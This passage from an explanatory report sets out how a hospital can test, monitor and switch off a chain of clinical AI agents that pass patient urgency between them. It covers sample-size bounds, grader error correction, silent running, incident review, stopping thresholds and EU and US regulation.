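| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model, its instructions or the test cases |

If the single agent does at least as well as the chain on urgent cases and raises no more false alarms, the hospital needs some other reason to keep the chain.

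### How many cases are enough

A short formula gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a test with no failures. If each run has the same probability p of losing the urgency flag, the probability of seeing no losses in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

With no losses in 300 runs, the true loss rate could still be about 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a hospital would need about 3,000 runs without a loss.

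| Flags lost in 300 independent runs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Running 30 patients ten times each gives fewer than 300 independent results, because a model that misses a finding once will often miss it again. A common correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per patient and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to just over 5%. Adding patients is therefore usually better than adding runs per patient.

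The bound also applies only to patients like those in the test. If the 300 cases include just five people with sepsis who seem well after fluids, the test offers little reassurance about the 71-year-old.

### Repeating the tests after a change

Changing the model in one role can change how the next agent reads its messages, so the hospital should test the whole chain whenever it replaces a model. The comparison is more sensitive if the old and new versions run on the same cases. Suppose the new version loses urgency in 15 cases that the old one handled correctly, and correctly handles 4 in which the old one lost it. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the hospital should treat the new version as probably worse.

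Shekkizhar and colleagues found that scores changed significantly when they replaced the lead agent, which submitted the final work, but that wins and losses roughly balanced when they replaced only the specialists. A new model for the diagnostic agent could similarly damage its messages without much effect on the chain's final score.

Designers will also adjust their prompts to fix the cases that failed, so the chain will score better on the next test than it would on new cases. The tester should keep some cases hidden and replace any that the designers have seen.

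### Synthetic patients and automatic graders

Invented patients are useful because the tester knows the intended answer, can change a single finding and can include rare dangers. But they tend to be tidier than real patients. An invented case rarely includes an interrupted conversation, a wrongly copied medicine or the grey skin that worries an experienced nurse. If a language model writes the cases, it may also describe symptoms in the way the tested model recognises most easily.

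The test set should therefore include de-identified records of real visits, especially visits in which staff missed an emergency. Clinicians should judge the urgency of these visits without seeing the chain's answers or the urgency level the original nurse assigned.

Language models can grade thousands of messages, but their own mistakes affect the result. Suppose 10 of 200 messages have lost urgency. A grader that catches 90% of the losses and wrongly flags 5% of intact messages will report about 18 or 19 losses, nearly twice the true number. A tester who knows both error rates can correct the total:

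true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 5%. To measure the grader's error rates, clinicians need to read a random sample of the messages it passed as well as those it flagged.

A grader can also be too harsh or too lenient. The model graders in *PatientAgentBench* were harsher on triage than clinicians. A grader from the same family as the agents may overlook the same errors the agents do. Shekkizhar and colleagues used agents to label much of their data and checked the most important labels by hand and against the logs, but acknowledge that the agents may still have missed some failures. A program should do as much of the grading as it can, such as comparing blood pressures, deadlines and owners with the record.

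### Running silently beside existing care

After the test cases, the chain can run on real patients while staff continue to work as usual and don't see its output. This silent period shows how the chain handles real records, late results and missing measurements. It can take weeks. If 3% of visits are emergencies, a department with 200 visits a day needs about 50 days, or 10,000 visits, to observe 300 emergencies.

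Even during a silent test, a clinician outside the treating team should promptly review every case that the chain rates as more urgent than staff did, and warn the team of any danger it missed.

Silent running also can't show how staff will respond to the chain's advice. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The bias increases in urgent situations, when there is little time to consider other information. The next stage should therefore be a small trial in which nurses record their own urgency level for each patient before they see the chain's.

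### Reviewing messages and incidents

Vatsal and colleagues found that about 98% of the clinical agents they reviewed had no means of detecting and correcting gradual changes in their own performance, so the hospital has to look for these changes.

Each week, clinicians can compare a random sample of messages about urgent patients with the original records. If 5% of messages lose urgency, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If 1% do, the chance is only about 40%, so clinicians need several weeks without finding one before they have much evidence that such losses are rare.

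Reviewers should also read messages in which an agent lowered the urgency, and trace the records of patients who returned to hospital or went to intensive care soon after discharge. They are more likely to find serious failures this way than in a random sample, but they can't use these cases to estimate how often failures occur.

Incident reports add cases that sampling misses. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, recommends using the hospital's existing incident system to record unsafe advice, near misses and any major decline in performance after an update. It also recommends sharing the details confidentially with an independent body. Each report about a chain should include every message and the version of every model, or investigators may not be able to reproduce the failure. A low number of reports is weak evidence that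 the chain is safe, because staff can't report the loss of a finding they never knew about.

### When to switch the chain off

Before the chain goes into use, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running, the hospital should set the conditions for stopping it. These thresholds are suggestions.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| A patient goes home although no doctor lifted a ban on discharge | Stop the discharge agent at once |
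| Four or more of the week's 50 sampled messages have lost urgency | Have staff write those messages until the designers find the cause |
| A supplier changes a model without notice | Stop that agent until the chain passes its tests again |
| The logs or the escalation timers fail | Switch off the whole chain |

The limit of four suits a chain that normally loses urgency in 2% of messages. At that rate, chance alone would trigger it in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate of loss rose to 10%, the first weekly sample would have about a 75% chance of triggering it. A single death or serious near miss should prompt an investigation whatever the sample shows.

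Switching off the chain is itself a handoff, from the agents to the staff. A separate program should therefore give the nurse in charge a list of every open escalation, pending result and ban on discharge. Staff also need to practise working without the chain, or they may hesitate to turn it off.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The provisions described below set requirements for the products and hospitals involved, but none sets a specific standard for what one clinical agent must pass to another.

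Annex III of the EU AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. The Act requires high-risk systems to have safeguards including risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these obligations. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation from 2 August 2028.

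Triage software may also be a medical device, so its supplier needs to work out which date applies. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns that the delay doesn't cover every obligation under the Act. The logging requirement could help an auditor trace a lost finding if the supplier logs the messages between agents as well as the final output.

In the United States, a software function that supports clinical decisions falls outside medical-device regulation only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional rather than direct one. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its advice independently. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for that review.

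Its January 2026 guidance isn't legally binding, but it suggests how the FDA would treat different agents.

| Agent's function | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Advises a nurse on emergency triage | Device, because the decision is time-critical |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to trigger immediate escalation | Device |
| Helps a doctor assemble discharge papers | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
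| Advises a patient or relative what to do | Device |

One chain can therefore combine regulated and unregulated functions. Whether a function is regulated also depends on the type of data it uses. The FDA generally doesn't count occasional vital signs as a "pattern", but a continuous stream of sensor readings can be one, and software that analyses it is a device. The guidance also recommends showing the professional any missing or unexpected data, which supports including a list of unknowns in each message.

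The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, deals with handoffs and AI in separate documents. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), effective from January 2026, require hospitals to have a handoff process that gives the giver and receiver of patient information a chance to discuss it. The requirement doesn't mention software agents, and it is unclear whether it covers a handoff between two of them. A hospital that applied the same standard to its chain of agents would need to let the receiving agent or a clinician question the sender.

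The Joint Commission's voluntary guidance on AI, written with the Coalition for Health AI, recommends local testing, more frequent checks for tools that influence clinical decisions, and an arrangement for suppliers to tell hospitals about model changes. It doesn't mention agents or handoffs. A hospital could write these recommendations into its contracts and add a right to inspect the messages between agents, because it needs those messages to measure how much urgency each handoff retains.
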